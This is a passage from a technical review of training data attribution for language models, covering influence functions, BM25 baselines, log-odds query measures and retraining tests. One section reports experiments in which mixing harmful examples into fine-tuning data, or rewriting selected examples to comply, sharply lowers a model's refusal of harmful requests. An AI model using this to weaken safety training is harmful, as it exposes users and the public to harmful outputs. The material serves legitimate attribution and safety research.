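Ruis and colleagues asked whether models solve problems by drawing on texts that contain the answer or on texts that show the method. For each of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on 40 factual and 40 reasoning queries. The reasoning queries covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations.

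They then searched each query's top 500 documents for the answer, using keywords and a larger language model, and checked the results by hand. For a reasoning query, they also counted the answer as found if a set of documents together contained the result of every step.

| Model | Factual queries with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning queries with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
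| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

Ruis and colleagues attribute the larger model's lower factual result to its more obscure questions, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened.

The low results for reasoning are informative only if the answers were in the 5 million documents. Ruis and colleagues looked for them in a random subset. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic queries, they found the result of a step in a document outside the top 500, but a full answer for only one. For slopes and linear equations, they found the results of only three steps. The evidence that the models were not retrieving answers is therefore stronger for arithmetic than for the other two tasks.

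The documents that did rank highly are more direct evidence. The top 100 documents included a formula or program for calculating a slope for 16 of the 20 slope queries on the smaller model and all 20 on the larger. Document scores also correlated between many queries that applied the same procedure to different numbers. They mostly did not correlate between factual queries, or between control queries that looked like the reasoning queries but needed no reasoning. Ruis and colleagues found that the layout of the reasoning steps explained some of the correlation, but they attribute most of it to the procedure.

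Code was heavily over-represented among the top documents for reasoning, and StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, appeared ten times as often as expected from its share of the corpus. Both were also over-represented among the most negative documents. Code therefore strongly affects these completions but does not always help.

### Texts that state a fact and texts that make it more likely

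Factual queries allow a stricter test, called fact tracing, because researchers can check whether a retrieved document states the fact. The usual baseline is BM25, a search formula that ignores the model and looks only at shared words:

$$\text{BM25}(d,q)=\sum_{w\in q}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{N-n_w+0.5}{n_w+0.5}\right)\frac{c_w}{c_w+k\,(1-b+b\,|d|/\bar d\,)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of documents, $n_w$ is the number that contain the word $w$, and $c_w$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in document $d$. The document's length is $|d|$, the average length is $\bar d$, and $k$ and $b$ are constants.

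The first factor gives rare words more weight. In a collection of a million documents, a word found in 100 of them gets a weight of 9.2, and a word found in half of them gets 0.69. The second factor limits how much repeating a word raises the score. With $k=1.2$ and a document of average length, this factor is 0.45 for one occurrence, 0.63 for two and 0.89 for ten, and it never exceeds 1. The constant $b$ controls how strongly the formula penalises long documents.

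Chang and colleagues compared BM25 with TrackStar, their gradient-based method, on 5,415 facts and a model with 8 billion parameters. They also tested Gecko, which represents texts as vectors to find those with similar meanings. They mainly measured retrieval by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first document that states the fact. A score of 1 means that document always came first. The table's last column gives the average rise in the correct answer's probability in the one-step training test from the previous section.

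| Texts searched | Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts stated in the top ten | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 0.592 | 77% | 0.41% |
| | Gecko | 0.620 | 79% | 0.31% |
| | TrackStar | 0.365 | 50% | 0.90% |
| All 365 million training passages | BM25 | 0.687 | 85% | 0.83% |
| | Gecko | 0.636 | 83% | 0.54% |
| | TrackStar | 0.338 | 52% | 2.11% |

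BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding texts that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's texts raised the answer's probability more than twice as much as training on BM25's. Training on Wikipedia sentences known to state the fact raised it by 0.52%, also less than training on TrackStar's texts did.

Many of TrackStar's texts made the answer more likely without stating the fact. About 62% contained at least part of the answer, which may make the model more likely to produce it. Others supported a guess. For an Ethiopian named Alemayehu Shumye, who died in Addis Ababa, the top text was about a different man named Alemayehu. For a Dutch writer's native language, the top text said that the writer was born in Amsterdam. Some results were noise, such as a podcast listing returned for a query about the city where Cadillac was founded.

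However, the probability test favours gradient methods. A training step follows a gradient, so its effect is close to what a gradient-based score estimates, whereas BM25 doesn't use gradients. The test also measures how much the finished model would gain from one more copy of a text, which may differ from how much the text helped it learn the fact originally. A text that was important early in training may add little at the end.

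TrackStar ranked higher the texts that state the facts as models grew larger and trained for longer. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that more capable models rely more on such texts.

Results also depend on the number of candidates. When Chang and colleagues replicated TRAK, an earlier gradient method, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 with 300 distracting sentences per fact but 0.001 with all 19.6 million. Success on a small candidate set can therefore be a poor guide to how well a method searches a corpus.

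### Selection by answer format

A shared answer format, like shared words, is a superficial property that can raise a score. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, described in the previous section, gradients depended more on an answer's format than on its subject. This was true at checkpoints from the earliest stages of pretraining onwards, so the effect does not come from fine-tuning.

Kim and colleagues then examined the fine-tuning examples that LESS, the method of Xia and colleagues, had selected from a large pool for three target benchmarks. The pool contained none of the benchmarks' own data. Single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selections for MMLU, whose answers are letters, as in the pool. Step-by-step answers were 2.4 times as common in the selections for BBH as in the pool, and short answers were 1.9 times as common in those for TydiQA.

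Kim and colleagues acknowledge that matching the format often improves benchmark results, so it may still be useful. They object to the claim that gradient similarity identifies examples that need the same skill. Their finding applies less directly to the work of Grosse and colleagues or Ruis and colleagues, who ranked pretraining text instead of fine-tuning examples and used an inverse Hessian. But a query whose completion has a distinctive layout could have the same problem. Part of the correlation that Ruis and colleagues found came from layout, which suggests that an inverse Hessian does not entirely remove the problem.

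### Agreement between methods

Methods that measure the same influence should rank training texts similarly. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. The methods used loss gradients, the model's internal activations, vectors from separate embedding models, or shared words. Scores from methods of the same kind agreed moderately. Agreement between different kinds was low and varied by task, but was consistent across models.

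Previous studies had found that similarity methods could often replace gradient methods, which take much more compute. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that these methods agree on which of two documents has more influence, even when their full rankings differ. They tested this by using the difference between two documents' scores under one method to predict which document another method would rank higher.

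The pairwise test is closely related to comparing full rankings. Kendall's $\tau$, a standard rank correlation, is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A $\tau$ of 0.2 means they agree on 60% of pairs. Schoenegger and Roth fit a separate predictor for each query, and it can reverse the first method's order if that predicts better, so its accuracy should be about $(1+|\tau|)/2$. The pairwise test can therefore give a better result than the average correlation mainly when two methods agree on some queries and systematically disagree on others.

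Comparing two methods also can't show which is right. They could agree because both respond to answer format, or disagree because only one is accurate. Testing their accuracy requires changing the training data and retraining the model.

### Deleting the highest-ranked examples

The best evidence that loss queries find text that affects the model comes from retraining tests by Ruis and colleagues. They fine-tuned a model, scored its fine-tuning examples by their influence on the loss for 50 validation examples, deleted the highest-ranked ones, and fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining examples. They repeated the second fine-tuning five times and compared ranking by EK-FAC with ranking by a plain dot product of gradients and with random deletion. The table shows results for the largest deletion in each test.

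| Test | Examples deleted | Random | Dot product | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text | 300 | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |
| Accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on DROP | 2,000 of 8,000 | 57% | 43% | 38% |
| Accuracy of the same model on RACE | 2,500 of 10,000 | 81% | 79% | 74% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the rise from 22.15 to 23.05 is about 0.04 nats per token. DROP questions require short written answers about a passage, and RACE questions are multiple choice. On both, removing the examples the loss query found reduced accuracy, even though accuracy is not differentiable. EK-FAC's advantage over the dot product was small on DROP, and the results on RACE varied a lot between runs. These experiments removed up to a quarter of a fine-tuning set, which is very different from removing a few documents from pretraining.

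Li and colleagues reached a much more negative conclusion in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned two models with about 7 billion parameters each, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. In one experiment, the training set contained 20 harmful examples, such as instructions for identity theft, among harmless ones. They tested whether each method, given a harmful reply from the fine-tuned model, ranked a harmful training example first.

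Two influence methods, LiSSA and a faster approximation called DataInf, did well when half of the examples were harmful. When only 8% were, their accuracy on Llama 2 dropped to 0.3% and 7.3%, respectively. A method that Li and colleagues call RepSim, which compares the model's internal activations for the reply and for each training example, was 97.7% accurate. RepSim was also much better at matching sentences with the same emotion or the same grammatical transformation. All the methods did well on arithmetic problems.

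Random guessing would have been right about 8% of the time, so noise alone cannot explain the 0.3%. A few harmless examples with large gradients probably ranked first for almost every query, the same problem that led Barshan and colleagues to normalise influence scores.

Most of these tests also measure whether the top-ranked example belongs to the same category as the query, not whether it affected the reply. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tuned new models on the examples each method ranked highest. RepSim's selections again gave better results for emotions and grammar, and similar results for arithmetic. This comes closer to a causal test, but it measures how useful a small set of examples is on its own, not how the model would change if those examples were removed from the full training set.

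### Rewriting instead of deleting

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared how several changes to the same training examples affect abstention, meaning a model's refusal to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Their query measure was the average log probability per token of 300 reference replies that abstain. They ranked the fine-tuning data of four models with EK-FAC and selected the top and bottom 2.5%. They then retrained the models, with the data in the same order, after deleting those examples, doubling their weight, or rewriting the responses while keeping the instructions.

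Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and unstable effects, sometimes opposite to the predicted direction. Larger weight changes did not make the pattern clearer. Rewriting the responses so that they abstained raised the model's abstention rate, and rewriting them so that they answered lowered it. Rewriting the selected examples generally had a larger effect than rewriting random ones.

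Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with safety refusals on one model. The table shows results for the examples with the highest scores, which should most encourage refusal. Higher numbers mean safer behaviour. The unmodified model scored 0.792 on WildJailbreak and 0.841 on HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests.

| Change | WildJailbreak, selected | WildJailbreak, random | HarmBench, selected | HarmBench, random |
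|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.880 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.334 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the selected examples reduced safety less than deleting random ones, and doubling their weight slightly reduced safety instead of increasing it. Rewriting them to comply had a very large effect, although on WildJailbreak rewriting random examples had almost as large an effect. Rewriting them to refuse also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

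The contrast between deleting and rewriting is what we would expect from the formula, although these results do not show that influence scores predict the effect of deletion. In the three-token model, deleting 25 of the 500 a's raises $\log p$ for c by 0.025. Changing those 25 a's to c's raises it by 0.118, almost five times as much, because deleting an a only reduces the total count, while rewriting it increases the count of c. Luo and colleagues recalculated the scores with the rewritten responses, and responses that abstained scored much higher than the originals.

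### Three explanations for a failed test

A deletion test can fail because the curvature estimate is poor, because the deleted text really has little effect, or because the query measure doesn't capture the behaviour, and each cause needs a different remedy.

Li and colleagues put much of the blame on curvature. They argue that a LoRA-tuned model's Hessian has low rank, so the loss is flat in most directions and the damped inverse Hessian is close to the identity matrix divided by $\lambda$. The influence score would then be little more than a dot product of gradients. Consistent with this, LiSSA and the plain dot product had nearly the same accuracy in most of their tests.

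Low rank alone does not make LiSSA resemble the dot product. In a direction with curvature 4 and damping of 0.01, the correct multiplier is about 0.25, but the identity approximation gives 100. The approximation is accurate only in directions where the damping is much larger than the curvature. Completely flat directions meet this condition but don't affect the result, because with cross-entropy the training gradients have no component in the directions where the Gauss-Newton Hessian has zero curvature. LiSSA may have resembled the dot product because the damping was too strong, or because the solver, which starts from the uncorrected gradient, stopped too early. Testing a more accurate solver would show whether curvature was the problem. Curvature is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Luo and colleagues used EK-FAC and still found that deletion had weak effects.

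A small true effect is a good explanation for some failures but not others. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Llama 2 complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, and with 90.48% after fine-tuning on the mixed set. The harmful examples clearly mattered as a group, so a method that ranked them below harmless ones missed something important. Any one of them may still have mattered little, because the model could learn nearly the same thing from the other 19. The same redundancy could explain Luo and colleagues' results, if the remaining 97.5% of the data contained enough similar examples to replace the deleted ones. Deleting larger groups and averaging over several training runs would make a small effect easier to detect.

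For the third explanation, Li and colleagues point out that fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless and on harmful data moved its parameters the same distance, 0.13, but had completely different effects on its safety. They conclude that parameter changes are a poor guide to behaviour. Distance is a poor guide, but an influence score also depends on the direction of the change, through its product with the query gradient, so two changes of equal length can have very different scores.

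Luo and colleagues' measure can also miss the behaviour because it tracks the log probability of 300 particular replies, while their test of the retrained models counted abstentions in any wording. Deleting examples could make those replies less likely while the model goes on abstaining in other words. To distinguish this from a small true effect, researchers would need to measure both the log probability and the abstention rate after retraining. If neither changes, the deleted text had little effect, but if only the log probability changes, the measure doesn't capture the behaviour. In Ruis and colleagues' experiments the measure and the behaviour were much closer, because the correct answers were a single letter or a few words.

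## Does cross-entropy hide the tokens a model is sure of?

When a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.999, the cross-entropy on that token has almost no gradient. This is a problem for attribution, because by the end of training a model often gives probabilities near 1 to the tokens in the text it learned a fact from. Some researchers therefore replace the log probability with the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token.

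### The factor of 1 − p

The gradients of the two losses are

$$\nabla(-\log p)=-\frac{\nabla p}{p},\qquad \nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)=-\frac{\nabla p}{p}-\frac{\nabla p}{1-p}=-\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}.$$

Dividing the first by the second gives

$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{negative log-odds}}.$$

For a single token, the two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length.

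| Probability of the token | Cross-entropy (nats) | Log-odds | Factor 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.20 | 0.1 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.001 |

If two tokens have log-odds gradients of equal length, but the model gives one a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.999, the first token's cross-entropy gradient is 500 times as long as the second's.

The log-odds gradient does not shrink in this way. Its entry for the correct token's logit is always −1, and its entries for the other logits are positive and add up to 1. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* to show that the gradient's length over the logits is always between 1 and $\sqrt2$. In effect, the log-odds compares the correct token with all the other tokens combined, while a margin, covered in the next section, compares it with one other chosen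 token.

The bound covers only the logits. A gradient over the parameters also depends on how strongly the parameters affect the logits, and this effect could offset the factor of $1-p$. *ConfPO* (2025), a paper on training models from human preferences, suggests that it usually doesn't. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the gradient of a token's log probability shrank as the model's confidence in the token rose.

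### Where the switch changes a ranking

For a query with one answer token, switching to log-odds divides every training text's score by the same $1-p$, so the ranking stays the same. In the three-token model, c has a probability of 0.2, so dividing by 0.8 changes the score of an extra c from 4 to 5 and the score of an extra a or b from −1 to −1.25. Counting confirms the new values. The odds of c are 200 to 800, and an extra c makes them 201 to 800, which raises the log-odds by 0.00499. An extra a makes them 200 to 801, which lowers the log-odds by 0.00125.

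A longer completion is different because each token has its own factor. The table gives the scores for the query "a a c", first with the log-likelihood as the measure and then with the sum of the tokens' log-odds.

| Training token | Log-likelihood | Sum of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2.75 |
| b | −3 | −5.25 |
| c | 2 | 1 |

The log-likelihood ranks c first and the log-odds rank a first, because a is the token the model is surer of.

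The switch from log-likelihood to log-odds has to happen token by token, because the probability $p$ of a whole long completion is so small that $1-p$ is practically 1, which makes its log-odds practically the same as its log-likelihood.

This reweighting can easily go wrong because the tokens a model is surest of are often the second half of a name or a closing bracket. A token with a probability of 0.999 gets a weight of 1,000, compared with 2 for a token with a probability of 0.5. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues excluded from the loss the two formatting tokens around every answer, which the model predicted almost perfectly.

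The switch also gives confident answers more weight in an average over several queries. For single-token answers, it is close to dividing each score by the query's loss in nats, as Ruis and colleagues did, because the two divisors, $1-p$ and $-\log p$, are nearly equal when $p$ is close to 1. At a probability of 0.9, they are 0.1 and 0.105.

Cross-entropy has its largest effect inside the training documents, because a document's gradient sums the gradients of hundreds of tokens. After several passes of fine-tuning, a model may give a probability of 0.999 to the token that completes a fact and 0.5 to some arbitrary word in the prose around it. With cross-entropy, the arbitrary word counts for far more in the document's score than the factual token.

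### Log-odds in TRAK

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, chose the log-odds because it reduces a problem with thousands of possible answers to one with two. If $f=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, then $1+e^{-f}=1/p$, and so

$$-\log p=\log\!\left(1+e^{-f}\right).$$

The right-hand side is the loss of a logistic regression, for which statisticians already had a good estimate of the effect of removing one example. To use it, Park and colleagues treat $f$ as linear in the parameters near their trained values and compress each gradient with a random projection. For one trained model, the score is

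$$\phi(z_q)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_m)\,(1-p_m),$$

where $\phi$ is the compressed gradient of the log-odds, $\Phi$ stacks these gradients for all the training examples, and $p_m$ is the probability of the correct answer on training example $z_m$. The matrix in the middle plays the part of the inverse Hessian. TRAK then averages over several models and sets small scores to zero.

The factor $1-p_m$ turns the training example's log-odds gradient into a cross-entropy gradient. TRAK therefore uses log-odds for the query and cross-entropy for the training example, as the derivation of the influence function requires. On a two-class image dataset, omitting the factor lowered the datamodelling score, the rank correlation with the results of retraining, from 0.499 to 0.391. Omitting the matrix lowered it to 0.056.

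Log-odds also suit a method that adds up scores. Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 0.9999, and removing either of two groups of text lowers the log-odds by 2.3. Removing the first group lowers the probability to 0.999 and raises the loss by 0.0009 nats. Removing the second as well lowers the probability to 0.99 and raises the loss by a further 0.009 nats. The two groups have equal effects on the log-odds, but whichever is removed second has ten times the effect on the loss. Park and colleagues cite earlier theory and experiments in which the log-odds were close to a linear function of which examples were in the training set.

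The advantage of log-odds over loss is smaller than it may seem, because the datamodelling score uses only ranks. For a single-token answer and a single model, switching the query measure from loss to log-odds doesn't change the ranks of the predictions or the outcomes. The switch can matter when researchers average over models whose confidence differs, as Park and colleagues do.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* follows TRAK in using the negative log-odds as the query measure for its image classifiers, but uses the ordinary training loss for GPT-2. In both cases, it takes the training gradient from the training loss. It does not compare the two measures on the same task, so its results don't show which works better.

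For text, Park and colleagues add up the log-odds of the tokens to be predicted, and *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) describes a version that averages them. A single correction factor for the whole document is then no longer exact, since each token needs its own. Yu and colleagues' implementation uses 1 minus the document's average token probability. For a document of two tokens with probabilities 0.999 and 0.5, this weights both tokens by 0.25, whereas cross-entropy would weight them by 0.001 and 0.5.

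### The Controlled Attribution Benchmark

Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) to find out why attribution methods fail. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on invented facts. The model could have learned these facts only from the fine-tuning documents, so there is no doubt about which documents state them.

One task teaches functions that each return a fixed value. Each function and each value has its own new token in the model's vocabulary. Another language model wrote the documents in seven genres, including tutorials, cheat sheets and test files. Queries have the form "The output of f2(67) is" and use inputs from 1 to 100. The documents contain neither that phrasing nor those inputs, so the model can't answer by completing a remembered sentence.

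The other task teaches rules for sorting objects. For example, a suitcase goes to the Birch queue if it has a red strap and to the Cedar queue otherwise, whether or not it is torn, locked or heavy. The query describes a new object of the same kind, such as a valise, with a combination of properties that no document contains.

Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. In a second version of the function task, they also added one distractor for every document. A distractor is a single line that copies the query's wording and ends in the right answer but names a different function. A distractor has about 12 tokens, while an ordinary document has about 240 to 270.

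The evaluation metric was recall. If 50 documents state a fact, recall is the share of those 50 that a method places in its top 50. The usual scores did badly on the function task, where TRAK's recall fell from 0.88 with one document per fact to 0.07 with 50, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. With distractors, TRAK's recall was close to zero throughout.

Part of this decline may not be an error, since deleting one of 50 documents that state the same fact should hardly change the answer. The number of training steps was also roughly fixed, so the model was trained on each document about 200 times when each fact had one document, but only 4 times when each fact had 50.

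Yu and colleagues split each document's score by token and found that the useful part came from a few tokens. They therefore tried two changes. The first takes the training gradient from the log-odds, which for TRAK means dropping the correction factor. The second averages only the ten highest token scores in each document. The table gives the recall of a plain gradient dot product for one model trained with distractors and 50 documents for each of 50 facts.

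| Loss on the training documents | All tokens | Top 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

These experiments varied only the loss on the training documents. The query gradient always came from the log-odds of the answer token, even in the rows and columns labelled cross-entropy, and the curvature estimates for EK-FAC always came from cross-entropy. The results are therefore not evidence for log-odds as a query measure. Because every answer is a single token, using cross-entropy for the query would have given the same rankings.

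Averages over all the numbers of documents per fact show which change mattered in each task.

| Task | Method | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top 10 | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Dot product | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| | EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions with distractors | Dot product | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
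| | EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Sorting rules | Dot product | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| | EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Changing the loss was enough to solve the function task when there were no distractors. With distractors, selecting tokens helped, but much of its benefit comes from correcting for length. Yu and colleagues' usual score averages over a document's tokens, which favours the very short distractors. When they instead summed the log-odds scores over all the tokens, without any selection, recall rose from 0.05 to 0.85 for the dot product and from 0.18 to 0.99 for EK-FAC.

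EK-FAC's results also show that cross-entropy does not erase the evidence. With the top ten tokens, and with cross-entropy still as the loss, EK-FAC reached a recall of 0.87 to 0.89 on the function tasks. The inverse curvature can amplify a small gradient that lies in a direction few other texts' gradients share.

Switching from cross-entropy to log-odds changed which tokens scored highest, as expected. In one document about a sorting rule, cross-entropy gave its highest scores to the names of objects, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With log-odds, the words for the two queues scored highest, and the document ranked 12th. In the function documents, log-odds made the answer token 5 to 11 times as common among the ten highest-scoring positions as in the document overall, compared with at most 1.3 times for cross-entropy.

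TRAK's correction factor, $1-p$, was especially harmful when there were distractors. It averaged below 0.01 for the documents that stated the facts, because the model had memorised them, and about 0.2 for the distractors. Multiplying by it therefore gave the distractors at least 20 times as much weight, and no method that included it had a recall above 0.02.

TrackStar, Chang and colleagues' method, which scales each gradient to length 1, was an exception to the improvement. Its recall with distractors was only 0.13 after both changes. Yu and colleagues suspect that the scaling favours short documents, but did not test this.

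### Removing the text and retraining

Recall does not show whether the documents that log-odds gradients find had more effect on the model. Yu and colleagues tested this on FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark Park and colleagues had also used. Its training set has about 1.56 million short examples, each a sentence with a name or other item left out for the model to fill in, and its annotations record which examples state each fact.

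Park and colleagues found that BM25 was much better than TRAK at retrieving the examples that state a fact, with mean reciprocal ranks of 0.77 and 0.42. They then picked 50 facts that a 300-million-parameter model had learned in fine-tuning, removed the examples that each method ranked highest, and fine-tuned again. Removing TRAK's top-ranked examples lowered accuracy on the facts by 34%, while removing BM25's lowered it by 10%. Removing every example annotated as stating one of the facts lowered it by only 12%.

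One explanation they offer is that a model can combine facts. If one sentence places the largest pyramid in Giza and another places Giza in Egypt, the model could work out which country has the pyramid, though neither sentence counts as stating the answer. A model can also learn a pattern, so after reading that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian, it may work out what to call a person from Korea.

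Yu and colleagues repeated the test with the same kind of model and another 50 facts. For each method, they removed 11,522 examples (about 0.7% of the training set) and retrained, using eight seeds for each gradient method. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy on the 50 facts fell, relative to models retrained on the full data.

| Method | Published score | Log-odds on the training examples | Log-odds, top 10 tokens |
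|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | not available |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 |
| Dot product | 7 | 22 | 23 |

Removing the examples BM25 selected lowered accuracy by 15 points, and removing all the examples that state the facts lowered it by 9. The standard errors for the gradient methods are 2 to 4 points, so the gains from log-odds are much too large to be noise. Selecting the top ten tokens made little difference here.

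TRAK's fivefold improvement partly reflects a weak starting point. Park and colleagues averaged its scores over several models and found an effect of 34 points, while Yu and colleagues used one model and found an effect of 8 points with the published score. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Park and colleagues removed more examples and measured the drop from a model with 100% accuracy. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, retraining on the full data with a new seed gave an average accuracy of only 86%, so some of the original 34 points may not have come from removing text. EK-FAC's gain, from 30 to 44 points, is smaller but more convincing, because EK-FAC was already working well.

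The log-odds selections were also less specific to the 50 facts. Removing TRAK's log-odds selection lowered accuracy on other facts of the same type by 12 points, compared with 4 for the published score. For EK-FAC, the drops were 15 and 11 points. Some of the removed text apparently taught the model how to answer a type of question, as in the example of Bulgaria and Korea. Accuracy on facts of other types changed by at most 4 points.

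### Does a log-odds training gradient still measure influence?

The derivation of the influence function allows any differentiable measure on the query, including log-odds. But the model was trained to minimise cross-entropy, so adding or removing a training text changes the training loss by that text's cross-entropy. A log-odds gradient for the training text instead estimates the effect of adding the text with each token weighted by $1/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. A token with a probability of 0.999 would count a thousand times.

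The three-token model shows the error. With log-odds on the query's side only, the scores for the query c are 5 for an extra c and −1.25 for an extra a or b, which match the effects found by counting. With log-odds on both sides, the scores are 6.25 for c, −1.79 for b and −2.5 for a. This makes an extra a look twice as harmful as it is, and more harmful than an extra b, though the two have the same effect. The scores over the whole training set also no longer add up to zero.

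Yet the scores that depart from the derivation did better in the retraining test, probably because the derivative at the end of training poorly predicts the effect of removing text that the model has memorised. For example, a model might have a single parameter, the log-odds of one answer, and one training example that supports that answer. With a penalty of 0.0005 times the square of the parameter, training stops at a log-odds of 5.2, or a probability of 0.995. Without the example, the parameter would be zero, so removing the example lowers the log-odds by 5.2. The influence function predicts a fall of only 0.84, because the example's gradient is small by the end of training.

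The logistic regression formula behind TRAK corrects for this by dividing the estimate by 1 minus the example's leverage, a measure of how much the fit depends on that one example. Here the leverage is 0.84, and the corrected estimate is exactly 5.2. Park and colleagues leave the correction out of TRAK because it made no difference in their experiments. But most predictions in those experiments were probably supported by many examples, in which case each example has low leverage.

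In the same one-parameter model, a log-odds training gradient predicts a fall of 161, which is too high by a factor of 31. The cross-entropy prediction is too low by a factor of 6, so switching to log-odds does not correct the estimate. Log-odds keep memorised text from dropping out of the ranking, but the scores no longer predict the size of an effect.

This may also explain why dropping the factor $1-p_m$ hurt TRAK in Park and colleagues' test on images but helped it on FTRACE-TREX. The image test adds up the scores of a random half of the training set, so every score must be roughly the right size. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* notes that a single outlier can spoil such a sum. A test that removes the highest-ranked text requires only that the right examples come first. Each image also has only one label, so there are no tokens within an example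 to reweight.

The retraining results are a good reason to use log-odds on the training side when trying to find the text from which a model learned a fact during fine-tuning, but cross-entropy is still the right choice for predicting how much a query's loss will change.

Neither benchmark involved pretraining, where the balance could be different. A model usually sees a pretraining document only once or a few times, so it memorises less of the text. Many of the tokens it predicts with near certainty are obvious from grammar or punctuation, and log-odds would amplify those too. The CATT models are also unusual because fine-tuning on the invented facts lowered their accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, from 49.5% to between 20% and 34%.

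The answers in CATT are single tokens, so it's unclear how log-odds would work for a reply as long as the one in the shutdown query. Averaging the top tokens also requires choosing how many to keep. The best number was larger for the sorting rules than for the functions, and an investigator who doesn't already know the right documents has no direct way to find that number.

BM25 solved CATT almost perfectly without using the model. Its average recall was 1.00 on the functions and the sorting rules, and 0.96 with distractors, because the documents and queries share distinctive words. CATT therefore can't show that gradients find anything a word search would miss. FTRACE-TREX is better evidence on this point. BM25's selection there included 76% of the examples that state the facts, and EK-FAC's log-odds selection included only 27%, but removing EK-FAC's selection lowered accuracy about three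 times as much as removing BM25's.

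## Should the query compare a right answer with a wrong one?

A training text can raise the log probability of a completion for reasons unrelated to the question being asked. The log probability of "The boy hurt himself" rises when a model learns which pronoun refers back to a boy, but also when it learns more about boys, injuries or short sentences. Learning those things would raise the log probability of "The boy hurt herself" almost as much. Texts that help both sentences equally don't explain why the model chooses the right pronoun, but they may still rank first.

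Kim and colleagues found that an answer's format affects its gradient more than its subject does. Subtracting the gradient of a wrong answer in the same format should remove much of what the two gradients have in common.

### The margin

The margin is the log probability of the right answer $y^+$ minus the log probability of a wrong answer $y^-$ to the same prompt $x$:

$$m(\theta)=\log p(y^+\mid x;\theta)-\log p(y^-\mid x;\theta).$$

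Because influence is linear in the query measure, a training text's score on the margin is its score on the right answer minus its score on the wrong one. For example, suppose the gradient of the log probability is $(3, 1)$ for the right answer and $(3, -1)$ for the wrong one, where the first entry reflects their common subject. The gradient of the margin is then $(0, 2)$, so a text that teaches only the subject scores zero.

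In a language model, part of this cancellation is exact. "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself" have identical terms for every word before the last, so those terms cancel. At the word where they differ, the softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, so the margin there is the difference between the two words' logits. If the sentences continue after that word, their later terms don't cancel exactly, because each word follows a different context.

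In the three-token model, we can ask why the model gives c rather than b, or c rather than a.

| Training token | Log-likelihood of c | Margin of c over b | Margin of c over a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| b | −1 | −3.33 | 0 |
| c | 4 | 5 | 5 |

An extra a and an extra b raise the cross-entropy on c by the same amount. The margin of c over b depends only on the ratio of c's to b's in the training text, which is 200 to 300, so an extra a doesn't change it. An extra b makes the ratio 200 to 301 and lowers the margin by 0.00333, as the score predicts.

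A text can raise the margin without making the right answer much more likely. For example, removing one b raises the margin of c over b by 0.0033 but $\log p$ for c by only 0.001. The margin is therefore the wrong measure for explaining why a model gave an answer at all, as opposed to why it preferred that answer to another.

The contrast adds only the cost of one more query gradient, since the search itself uses the difference between the two.

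### The logistic margin loss

A model passes a test pair if its margin is positive. As with accuracy in general, this pass-or-fail result has no useful slope, so Dai and colleagues replace it with the logistic margin loss:

$$\ell_{\text{pair}}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad \sigma(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

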